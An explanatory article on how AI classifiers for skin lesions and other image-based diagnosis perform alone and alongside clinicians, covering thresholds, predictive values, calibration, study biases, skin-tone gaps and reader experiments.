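# Combining AI classifiers with clinical judgement in dermatology and other image-based diagnosis

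## What does a skin-lesion classifier tell a clinician?

A skin-lesion classifier is software that assigns a photograph of a mole, spot or sore to a diagnosis or a risk class, usually with a probability for each class. Similar classifiers exist for mammograms, microscope slides of tissue and endoscope video. A clinician who uses one also has the patient and their medical history to consider, and has to decide how much weight to give the software's answer. That depends on how often the answer is right and what kind of answer it is.

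Clinics can use the software in different roles. As an adviser, it displays its output while the clinician is making the diagnosis. As a second reader, it checks a case after the clinician has judged it (in the NHS, "second read" means the reverse, with a clinician reviewing the case after the software). In triage, it sorts the queue so that suspicious lesions reach a specialist first. As sole decider, it determines what happens to a case without a clinician looking at the image, for instance by discharging a patient from an urgent pathway.

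### The lesions and the route to a diagnosis

Melanoma is the cancer clinicians most fear missing. It starts in melanocytes, the cells that give skin its colour, and a surgeon can cure early melanoma with a simple excision. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, puts five-year relative survival (which leaves out deaths from other causes) at 100% for melanoma that has not spread and 34% once it has reached distant parts of the body.

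Basal cell carcinoma is far more common than melanoma and far less dangerous. It rarely spreads, but it destroys the tissue around it if untreated. According to NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022), it accounted for more than 155,000 of England's roughly 215,000 new skin cancers in 2018, compared with about 45,000 squamous cell carcinomas and 15,000 melanomas. Squamous cell carcinoma is more dangerous than basal cell carcinoma but less dangerous than melanoma. According to a local NHS referral form, North Yorkshire CCG's *Suspected Skin Cancer* (2022), it can invade nearby tissue, spread to the lymph nodes and reach distant organs, most often the lungs.

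Actinic keratoses are scaly patches on sun-damaged skin. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) write in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* that some specialists class them as an early, non-invasive form of squamous cell carcinoma and others as a precursor, but both groups agree that they can progress to the invasive disease. Anyone who builds a classifier has to count them as either cancer or non-cancer, and the software's accuracy "for cancer" depends on that choice.

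Most of the lesions a clinic sees are harmless, such as ordinary moles, seborrhoeic keratoses (warty growths on older skin) and solar lentigines (sun spots). Some closely resemble malignant lesions. For example, an inflamed type of benign keratosis can look so much like melanoma that doctors often biopsy it.

In England, diagnosis starts with a GP, who can assess a pigmented lesion using the checklist in Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer*. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. A total of three or more means an urgent referral. GPs can also refer suspected squamous cell carcinoma urgently, but they usually refer suspected basal cell carcinoma routinely, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors. Under *Quality statement 2* (2016)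 from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, patients referred urgently should have a diagnosis or the all-clear within 28 days.

A dermatologist then assesses the lesion, either in person or from images (teledermatology), often using dermoscopy, which is examination through an illuminated magnifying lens. An ordinary close-up photograph is enough for many benign lesions, but pigmented lesions and melanoma also need a dermoscopic image, according to NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap*. The dermatologist reassures and discharges most patients at this stage. If doubt remains, a surgeon removes or samples the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This examination, called histopathology, is the usual reference standard for whether a lesion was cancer.

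### From labelled photographs to a percentage

The network used in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) shows how training works. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues started with a network that other researchers had already trained on everyday photographs, which gave it a head start in recognising edges, textures and shapes. They then trained it further on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Vienna and Queensland in seven diagnostic groups. For each batch of 32 images, the training program compared the network's probabilities with the correct labels and computed a penalty, which was large when the correct diagnosis had received a low probability. It then adjusted the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the images, but ended early if results on held-back images stopped improving.

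On a separate test set, the finished network named the right diagnosis for 80.3% of images. Its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, which counts rare ones as much as common ones, was 77.7%. This average is worth asking for because common diagnoses can dominate overall accuracy. *Advancements and challenges of artificial intelligence in dermatology* (Yu, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) counts 6,705 images of moles in the HAM10000 dataset. A program that answered "mole" for every image in that dataset would be right about 67% of the time and would miss every melanoma. A 2026 review, *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning*, warns against relying on overall accuracy for this reason.

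Newer systems need fewer labels. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, first trained their model, PanDerm, on more than 2 million skin images without using diagnoses as the target. The model learned partly by reconstructing the network's internal representation of hidden portions of an image. They then adapted it to particular tasks with labelled examples, and it often beat existing models while using a tenth of the labelled data. Needing fewer labels helps because a trustworthy one requires a biopsy, a long follow-up or an expert's time.

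Classifiers differ in what they show the clinician. In the network of Tschandl and Rinner, a final step called softmax turns the raw scores into seven percentages, one for each diagnosis, that add up to 100. The software can display all seven, or pool the diagnoses into benign and malignant and show one number, such as "84% malignant". It can also compare the network's internal description of the new image with those of stored images and display the four nearest matches from each diagnosis. The systematic review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* describes other systems that list only the three most likely diagnoses.

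The simplest output, a single label, needs the most careful reading. DERM, which some NHS services use for triage, gives one suspected diagnosis per lesion. If a lesion has features of more than one type, the software picks the most severe, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). So a label of "melanoma" may mean only that melanoma was the most severe type whose features the software detected, even if another diagnosis is more likely.

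### What a flag is worth

Someone has to set the probability of cancer above which the software flags a lesion. If the threshold is 50%, the software misses a melanoma that scores 30%. Lowering the threshold to 10% catches that melanoma but also flags every harmless mole that scores 15%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, and specificity is the share of non-cancers that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The choice of threshold is partly a value judgement about how many false alarms a clinic will accept to avoid one missed cancer.

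When the software flags a lesion, the clinician needs to know how likely it is to be cancer. This probability is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the probability that a cleared lesion is harmless. Sensitivity and specificity are different because they give the probability that the software classifies a lesion correctly when its true diagnosis is already known. Both predictive values depend on how common cancer is among the patients in question.

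NICE reports that 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so out of 1,000 patients referred, 60 would have it and 940 would not. This example assumes the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%, figures that appear in NICE's assessment of DERM.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 517 | 574 |
| Cleared | 3 | 423 | 426 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

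Of the 574 flagged lesions, 57 are cancer, or about 10%. Of the 426 cleared lesions, 3 are cancer, or about 0.7%. As a formula, with every quantity as a fraction:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here that is 0.057 ÷ (0.057 + 0.517), or 0.099.

A clinician learns much more from this software's clearances than from its flags. Before the software ran, each patient had a 6% chance of cancer. A flag raises that only to 10%, while a clearance cuts it to 0.7%, a more than eightfold reduction. Treating a flag as a diagnosis is a serious mistake, since nine in ten flags are false alarms.

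The same software's results would mean something different in a clinic where cancer is more or less common. According to NHS England, around 7% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, but the share ranges from 2% to 19% depending on the area. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a flagged lesion is cancer about 3% of the time where 2% of referrals are cancer, and about 29% of the time where 19% are. A cleared lesion is cancer about 0.2% of the time in the first area and 2.5% in the second.

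The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 95% sensitivity is a round figure NICE's assessors used. The 45% specificity comes from a single study, and two others put it between 70% and 73% for the same software. At 73%, a flag would mean cancer about 18% of the time. The 6% is also uncertain. NICE describes it as the share with skin cancer, but *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria* (O'Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah, 2024) gives the same 6% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma alone, and NHS England's roadmap gives about 8% for those two. The 6% therefore probably leaves out basal cell carcinoma. If it does, some of the 940 "non-cancers" are basal cell carcinomas, and flagging them would be correct.

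The percentages a classifier displays may also be poorly calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the lesions to which it gives a 20% probability of cancer, about 20% are cancer. Good sensitivity and specificity do not guarantee this. If every percentage and the threshold were halved, the classifier would flag the same lesions, but its percentages would correspond to different risks. Softmax ensures only that the percentages add up to 100. Training can also distort them. Tschandl and Rinner, for example, weighted the training penalty by how common each diagnosis was, a standard remedy for unbalanced data that tends to inflate the percentages for rare diagnoses. A classifier that is well calibrated in a referral centre where melanoma is common will give estimates that are too high in a clinic that sees few melanomas. Unless someone has checked the percentages against outcomes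 in similar patients, it is safer to read "84% malignant" as "high on this classifier's scale" than as an 84% chance of cancer.

### How researchers test the software

The simplest test runs the software on stored images with known diagnoses and counts its errors. In a reader study, clinicians diagnose stored images, often with and without the software's help. In Tschandl and Rinner's main experiment, 302 participants from 41 countries diagnosed batches of 28 images, first unaided and then with one form of support. Such a study can isolate the effect of the display, but its conditions are artificial. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and each batch held four images of each of seven diagnoses. The researchers counted three of those diagnoses as malignant, so 43% of the lesions were malignant, compared with 6% in the NHS example.

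A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, including those with blurry photographs or unusual lesions, and compares the software's output with the diagnosis they eventually receive. A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to care with or without the software. This is the most reliable way to learn whether the software changes what happens to patients, because random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects.

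All of these designs depend on establishing which lesions were cancer, but surgeons do not cut out lesions that look harmless. Verification bias is the distortion that results when only biopsied lesions have a known answer. If surgeons biopsied every lesion the software flagged among the 1,000 referrals and none that it cleared, the records would hold 57 cancers and 517 non-cancers, all flagged. An analyst who counted only biopsied lesions would report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, when the true figures are 95% and 45%. Real clinics are less extreme, but the bias still raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity, because some missed cancers and easy clearances are not counted.

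When a lesion has no pathologist's diagnosis, researchers rely on other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. More than half of the lesions in HAM10000 have a pathologist's diagnosis. For the rest, Tschandl and colleagues mostly accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half, or accepted a typical benign lesion if two experts independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis. They also left out cases in which the pathologist's report was ambiguous. The resulting labels are clean, but the test is probably easier than clinical practice, because the software is unlikely to misclassify a lesion that two experts find unmistakable.

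The study behind the 45% specificity relied on a single dermatologist's opinion for lesions that had not been biopsied, which NICE's committee saw as a risk of bias. If that dermatologist missed a cancer and the software flagged it, the flag would have counted as a false alarm. DERM's manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 97% using routine data from NHS services that had assessed 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of those lesions had both an assessment by a recent version of the software and a usable final outcome.

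## How accurate are classifiers on their own, and where do they fail?

The claim that software can match dermatologists dates from a 2017 paper on "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks". Two years later, Brinker and colleagues reported that a network trained on dermoscopic images had "performed on par with 145 dermatologists" in classifying melanoma. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) still cites both papers. Luc Thomas, a French professor of dermatology, argues in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that most such comparisons were unfair to the humans because they were little like a consultation with a real patient.

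### A more realistic contest

Thomas, Julien Anriot and colleagues published a harder test in JAMA Dermatology in June 2026. They used 1,117 cases, each with the patient's demographics, the history of the lesion, at least one ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. They kept the uneven picture quality of routine practice and deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The 652 physicians took the test a total of 1,092 times. Each judged 100 randomly assigned cases, while the software assessed the full set, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts*. The main measure was how often the reader chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine.

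| Reader | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation neural network | 56.7% |

PanDerm, the model pre-trained on 2 million skin images, was about as accurate as physicians with three to ten years of experience. It beat those with less than three years, who scored 68.2% according to HMP Global Learning Network. That figure presumably covers physicians with one to three years, since beginners scored 59.1%. The older network did worse than every group of physicians, including the beginners. The gap between the two generations of software was larger than the gap between novices and experts, so "AI" is too broad a category to judge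 as a whole.

PanDerm's image-only version did better than the physicians on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 against their 0.65. One reason is that some diagnostic errors don't affect this score. Software that mistakes a seborrhoeic keratosis for a mole has still correctly classed the lesion as benign, and software that confuses a basal cell carcinoma with a squamous cell carcinoma has still correctly classed it as malignant. An expert's ability to tell these lesions apart therefore doesn't improve their score on the benign-or-malignant question.

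The other reason is specificity. PanDerm correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians. The researchers attribute this to caution, since physicians accept false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and balanced accuracy does not reward that preference. But caution can't fully explain the gap. Taken at face value, the averages imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm (twice 0.82, minus 0.94) and 65% for the physicians as a group, so the average physician raised more false alarms without catching more cancers. PanDerm also had a higher area under the curve, at 0.91 against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, and it does not depend on the threshold chosen.

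Neither result justifies letting the software clear patients at that threshold. A sensitivity of 70% means missing three cancers in ten, and the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all.

Results vary even more in real clinics. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026) covers ten studies, most of them prospective. Across six sets of results for software alone, sensitivity ranged from 16% to 97% and specificity from 37% to 98%. Clinicians using dermoscopy also varied widely, with sensitivity between 42% and 97%. Most of the studies enrolled lesions that a clinician already found suspicious or planned to biopsy, so we can infer little from these figures about screening people who have no worrying lesion.

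### General-purpose models

Anyone with a phone can now show a mole to a general-purpose AI model, the kind that powers chatbots. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of the strongest, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (Lynch 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*). He drew 200 lesions at random from MILK10k, a public collection that pairs a close-up photograph of each lesion with a dermoscopic image. He gave the models both pictures and asked for the most likely of six diagnoses. For comparison, he fine-tuned Inception v3, a network Google published in 2015, for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images, after removing every picture of the test lesions and of the patients they came from.

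| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The overall gap, 62% against 42%, is too large to be luck, but the difference on melanoma, 13 against 11 out of 30, could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on basal cell carcinoma is also less impressive because it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions, and it was correct for only 25 of them.

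The old network identified more melanomas than GPT-6 Astra, but it isn't necessarily safer, because it also labelled more melanomas as harmless. It misdiagnosed 17 of the 30 melanomas, labelling 8 as moles and 6 as seborrhoeic keratoses, so 14 received a harmless diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra gave a harmless label to at most 8. It labelled another 14 as basal cell carcinoma, which is the wrong cancer but would still keep the patient in care.

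Lynch worked alone and published the results on his own laboratory's website, and newer versions of both general-purpose models have since come out. Every lesion in the test had been biopsied, so even the harmless ones had worried a clinician. All three systems would probably do better on the plainly benign moles that are common in clinics. The old network also had the advantage of being trained on the archive through which MILK10k was released, whereas the general-purpose models were given only a prompt.

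Other tests of general-purpose models, all on earlier versions, had similar results. *GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these models' accuracy for melanoma as still inferior to that of specialised networks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* reports best results of roughly 50% to 75% for ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in detecting and subtyping basal cell carcinoma. In radiology, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 reached 52.8% accuracy for malignancy on a set of mammograms, compared with a reported 82.3% for a specialised model.

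### Consumer apps

Apps sold to the public for checking moles do no better. Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a study, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine on 1 December, of ten AI apps available in April 2026. The researchers tested each app on two photographs from each of 193 patients with a confirmed lesion. Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to about 80%, according to a Russian science magazine's report, *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026).

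Two apps reached a sensitivity of 90%, but neither also had high specificity. For melanoma alone, two apps detected every case, but their specificity was at most 15%. If 6% of lesions were melanoma, a positive result from such an app would raise the probability of melanoma only to 7%. Another app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, as the dermatologist Angela Lamb, who did not work on the study, points out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Clinicians should therefore give a patient's app result almost no weight in either direction, unless they know which app produced it and how that app performed.

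### Unfamiliar lesions, poor photographs and missing history

Classifiers do worst on conditions that were missing from their training data. Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports a study led by the dermatologist Veronica Rotemberg in which algorithms averaged 59% accuracy overall but only 6% for a diagnosis they had not seen in training. The softmax step in a standard classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the diagnoses on its list, so one of them ranks first even when the lesion is something else, such as a Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The display may not show that the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. A designer can add an "unknown" category or a check for unusual images, but the clinician has to find out whether the tool has either feature.

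Classifiers can miss a familiar disease when it appears on an unusual part of the body. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that many of the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed in Anriot's study were acral (on the hands or feet). The researchers suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas.

In the same study, adding clinical photographs and patient data to the dermoscopic image lowered PanDerm's accuracy from 72.2% to 66.3%, although physicians benefit from such context. The researchers think this probably happened because the model was trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. A clinic could cause the same failure by photographing lesions from a different distance than the developers did.

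Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, measured the combined effect of everyday photographs and harder cases. They used 5,811 hospital consultations, covering skin disease in general, to test five language models that accept images. GPT-4.1, the best of the five, included the right diagnosis among its top three for 32% to 49% of cases in three public collections, but for 25% of the hospital cases when given images alone. Picture quality explains only part of the drop, because 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with under 20% in the public collections. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the drop is more informative than the scores themselves.

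In the same study, adding the referring clinician's notes raised GPT-4.1's score from 25% to 39%. The model scored 47% when the notes named a suspected diagnosis and 32% when they didn't, which suggests that some of the gain came from repeating the clinician's guess. The model's agreement with a diagnosis it was given is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. When the notes suggested no diagnosis, adding them also turned about a third of the model's previously correct answers into wrong ones.

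### Skin tone

Dermatologists usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which *CAMEO* (2026) defines as running from type I, very light skin that always burns, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that never burns. Most skin-cancer image collections contain mainly lighter skin. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues documented the consequences of this imbalance with Diverse Dermatology Images, a Stanford collection of 656 biopsy-confirmed photographs that covers the whole scale. Researchers have since used the collection to test newer models.

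In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) ran ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 photographs. A model scored 3 points for ranking the correct diagnosis first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for leaving it out of its top three. For cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 on the two lightest skin types, 2.09 on the middle two and 0.65 on the two darkest. ChatGPT averaged 1.37, 1.45 and 0.69. Neither model showed a comparable drop for benign lesions on dark skin, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden much of the problem. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy.

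*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found no such gap. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on dermoscopic images of 460 lesions from MILK10k, with 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. This offers limited reassurance, because the model's overall accuracy in classifying lesions as benign or malignant was 56%, not much better than guessing, which left little room for it to do worse in some groups. MILK10k also contained only six lesions in its darkest original category, which the researchers merged with the next one. Dermoscopic images may also vary less with skin tone than the ordinary photographs in the Stanford set. The evidence for a gap in ordinary photographs of cancers is stronger, though it rests on 48 malignant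 images of dark skin from one centre.

Models built for dermatology also perform poorly on some skin types. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their accuracy on the skin-type group where each does worst. On the Stanford photographs, the medical model LLaVA-Med scored 1.4% on skin types V and VI. SkinGPT-R1, which was designed with fairness in mind, had a worst-group score of 7.1%, five times higher but still too low to be useful in a clinic.

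The most likely remedy is more training images of the relevant skin tones and lesion types. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reports that accuracy tended to rise with the number of training images of similar skin tone, and that averages over Fitzpatrick types can hide poor results for people whose skin is unusual within their type. Adding images of darker skin may not be enough for melanoma, because acral melanoma makes up a larger share of cases in people with darker skin. A collection could include many images of dark skin but very few of melanomas on the soles of the feet.

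### What to find out before relying on a tool

To decide how much weight to give a classifier, a clinician needs its sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use, measured on patients like their own. The accuracy reported on a public image set is a poor substitute, and so is balanced accuracy, which can look excellent even when the software misses three cancers in ten. The clinician also needs to know how the testers confirmed that the lesions the software cleared were harmless.

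The clinician should know which diagnoses the tool can give and what it outputs for a lesion that fits none of them. They should also know whether it needs a dermoscopic image or an ordinary photograph, and from what distance the image should be taken. If the developer can't supply results for dark skin or for palms and soles, the clinician should give no weight to a reassuring answer in those cases.

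The number of cancers behind each figure matters as much as the figure itself. An app that caught all 20 melanomas in the Northwestern study would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, but an app that misses one melanoma in seven on average would also catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Results for individual skin tones or body sites often rest on even fewer cancers. Each figure also applies only to the software version tested, and an update can change the app's accuracy without changing its name.

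## Do clinicians diagnose better with AI in experiments?

In experiments, clinicians mostly diagnose better with AI when the task is to name a lesion from a picture. Much of the later work builds on the 2020 experiment by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, in which 302 participants diagnosed dermoscopic images with and without a neural network's help. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were dermatology residents and an eighth were GPs. Choosing among seven diagnoses, they were right 63.6% of the time on their own and 77.0% of the time when they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis.

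### The form of the help

The researchers tested three displays of the network's output. A fourth kind of support showed the percentage of votes each diagnosis had received from people in an earlier study.

| Support | Mean time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 seconds | |
| AI probability for each diagnosis | 4.6 seconds | Up 13.3 points |
| AI probability of malignancy | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
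| Similar images found by the AI | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Votes of earlier human raters | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

The malignancy score probably failed because raters had to choose between specific diagnoses, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and a score of "84% malignant" doesn't distinguish between them. Raters did use the score sensibly. When they switched an answer between benign and malignant, their average cut-off was below 25%, not 50%, so they leaned towards caution without being told to. The researchers suggest that a single score might suit a yes-or-no decision about biopsy, but they didn't test that.

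The similar images took much more work to use because raters had to infer the answer from resemblances. This took about three times as long as answering unaided, and raters opened fewer of the images as the test went on. The experiment tested only one layout, so a better display might still help.

The response times are weak evidence about whether AI speeds up diagnosis. Raters always answered unaided first, so the 4.6 seconds covers only the extra time they spent on an image they had already studied.

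### Who gained, and on which lesions

Inexperienced raters gained more on average than experienced ones. Those with the least experience changed 26.0% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the probabilities, while experts changed 14.7%. But the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain between raters.

Confidence mattered more among the experts. They gained 13.4 percentage points on lesions they were unsure about and nothing on lesions they were confident about (a change of −0.7 points). Tschandl and colleagues conclude that a confident expert should ignore the software or leave it off. The result supports this advice only weakly, because only 15 raters had more than ten years' experience and the researchers inferred confidence from speed, counting any answer faster than the rater's own average as confident. The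 confidence interval for lesions the experts were confident about also runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Yan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with PanDerm, their newer model. The accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw the model's probabilities for the same seven diagnoses. The researchers grouped the clinicians by their scores on introductory tests, which are a better guide to skill than years in practice. Accuracy rose by 17 points in the weakest group, 12 in the middle group and 6 in the strongest, although the strongest group had only nine members. For melanoma alone, accuracy rose from 69% to 83%.

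This study used the same website and pool of 1,511 test images as the 2020 study and involved some of the same researchers, so the two are not fully independent. It shows that the gain recurs with a stronger model, but it can't show that the gain would hold for a different set of lesions.

The benefit also varied by diagnosis. In the 2020 experiment, the largest gain was 31.5 points, for pigmented actinic keratoses. These made up only 3% of the images in the test pool, but every batch contained equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, so they accounted for about 4.5 of the 13.3 points of average improvement. A clinic that sees mainly moles and seborrhoeic keratoses can expect a smaller overall gain from the same software.

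The researchers also worked out why the network diagnosed these lesions so well. Maps of the image regions that influenced its answer showed that, for actinic keratoses, it relied more on the skin around the lesion. This skin always shows the chronic sun damage that causes these lesions, but people tend to look only at the lesion. After a lecturer told 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin, their accuracy on pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% without the help of software. Some of what a classifier adds can therefore be taught, at least when someone can work out what information it uses.

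AI support also helped with dermoscopic photographs that patients had taken of their own pigmented lesions, bringing the least experienced raters up to expert level. The network alone was less accurate on patients' photographs, correctly diagnosing 53.9% of them, compared with 76.2% of the curated images. It still flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and cleared 59.2% of those without it. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because a single suspicious photograph was enough to flag a patient and none of the patients had a melanoma.

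All these gains depend on the software usually being right. In a follow-up with 155 raters, the researchers altered some of the network's correct outputs to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median rater had gained 9.5 points with the genuine outputs but lost 6.3 points with the altered ones. Every experience group, including the experts, did worse with the altered outputs.

### Did the pair beat either alone?

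The abstract of the 2020 paper says that good AI support improves accuracy "over that of either AI or physicians alone". In August 2026, *Man, Machine, or Both?* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on dermoscopy, still cited the study as showing that collaboration beat either alone.

In the main experiment, the network's help brought clinicians up to about the network's own accuracy, but not above it. Clinicians with its help averaged 77.0%, and the network alone averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. The network's average gives each diagnosis equal weight, as the clinicians' batches did, so the two figures are comparable.

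The claim rests on a separate calculation. For each of 600 images, the researchers drew three to five ratings at random, converted the votes into percentages, averaged these with the network's probabilities, and took the top diagnosis. Single raters were right 64.8% of the time, simulated groups 73.7%, the network alone 76.9%, and the groups combined with the network 81.0%. However, no rater in this calculation consulted the software or changed their mind, and few clinics could spare three to five readers for every mole.

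PanDerm's results follow the same pattern. The model scored 81% alone, against 80% for the clinicians using it. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, 37 doctors and other health workers diagnosed ordinary photographs covering 128 skin conditions. On a scale from 1 (a potentially dangerous mistake) to 4 (an exact match), they averaged 2.83 alone and 3.08 with PanDerm's suggestions, while PanDerm averaged 3.6 alone. The readers often kept their own diagnosis when PanDerm's was better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. Across ten datasets, several of them medical, people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own view only 34% of the time.

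### The pooled estimate

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled ten studies of skin-cancer diagnosis, including the 2020 experiment. Clinicians had a sensitivity of 74.8% and a specificity of 81.5% alone, and 81.1% and 86.1% with AI. These are the main pooled figures for assisted diagnosis, but they are getting old, because the search for studies ended in November 2022. An October 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, still relies on the meta-analysis.

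At those averages, clinicians using AI in a clinic with 1,000 referrals and 60 cancers would catch about 49 cancers instead of 45, and raise about 131 false alarms instead of 174. Greater suspicion alone can't explain both improvements, because it would increase false alarms. Clinicians outside dermatology improved most, by 13 points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity.

It wouldn't be safe to carry those numbers straight into a clinic, however.

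Most of the studies took place in experimental settings, and they differed in their software, tasks and clinicians. The confidence intervals with and without AI overlap, partly because the analysis treated the two sets of results as coming from separate groups of clinicians, although most studies tested the same people twice.

Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) published a newer meta-analysis, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, covering studies up to July 2025 that had enrolled patients prospectively. It doesn't replace these figures because only one of the 11 studies they found reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI, which left no results to pool.

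Radiology has more studies and a similar result. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 66% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity from 82% to 87%. The reviewers describe the overall difference as not statistically significant.

### Generalists, specialists and skin tone

The largest experiment on skin tone concerned rashes and other inflammatory-looking diseases, not moles. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. Participants entered up to three diagnoses for each photograph. If the AI's answer differed from theirs, they could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first.

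The task was hard even for dermatologists, whose leading diagnosis on the eight main diseases was right 27% of the time unaided and 36% with AI. Primary care physicians improved from 13% to 22%, so with AI they were still less accurate than dermatologists without it. The researchers also tested a version of the software that they had artificially improved by correcting most of its mistakes, which raised its accuracy from 47% to 84%. With that version, primary care physicians were four percentage points more accurate than unaided dermatologists.

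Both groups of physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they saw any AI output. With AI assistance, the gap grew by five points among primary care physicians, even though the software itself was about equally accurate across skin types. Their accuracy improved by roughly eight points on light skin but only three on dark. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

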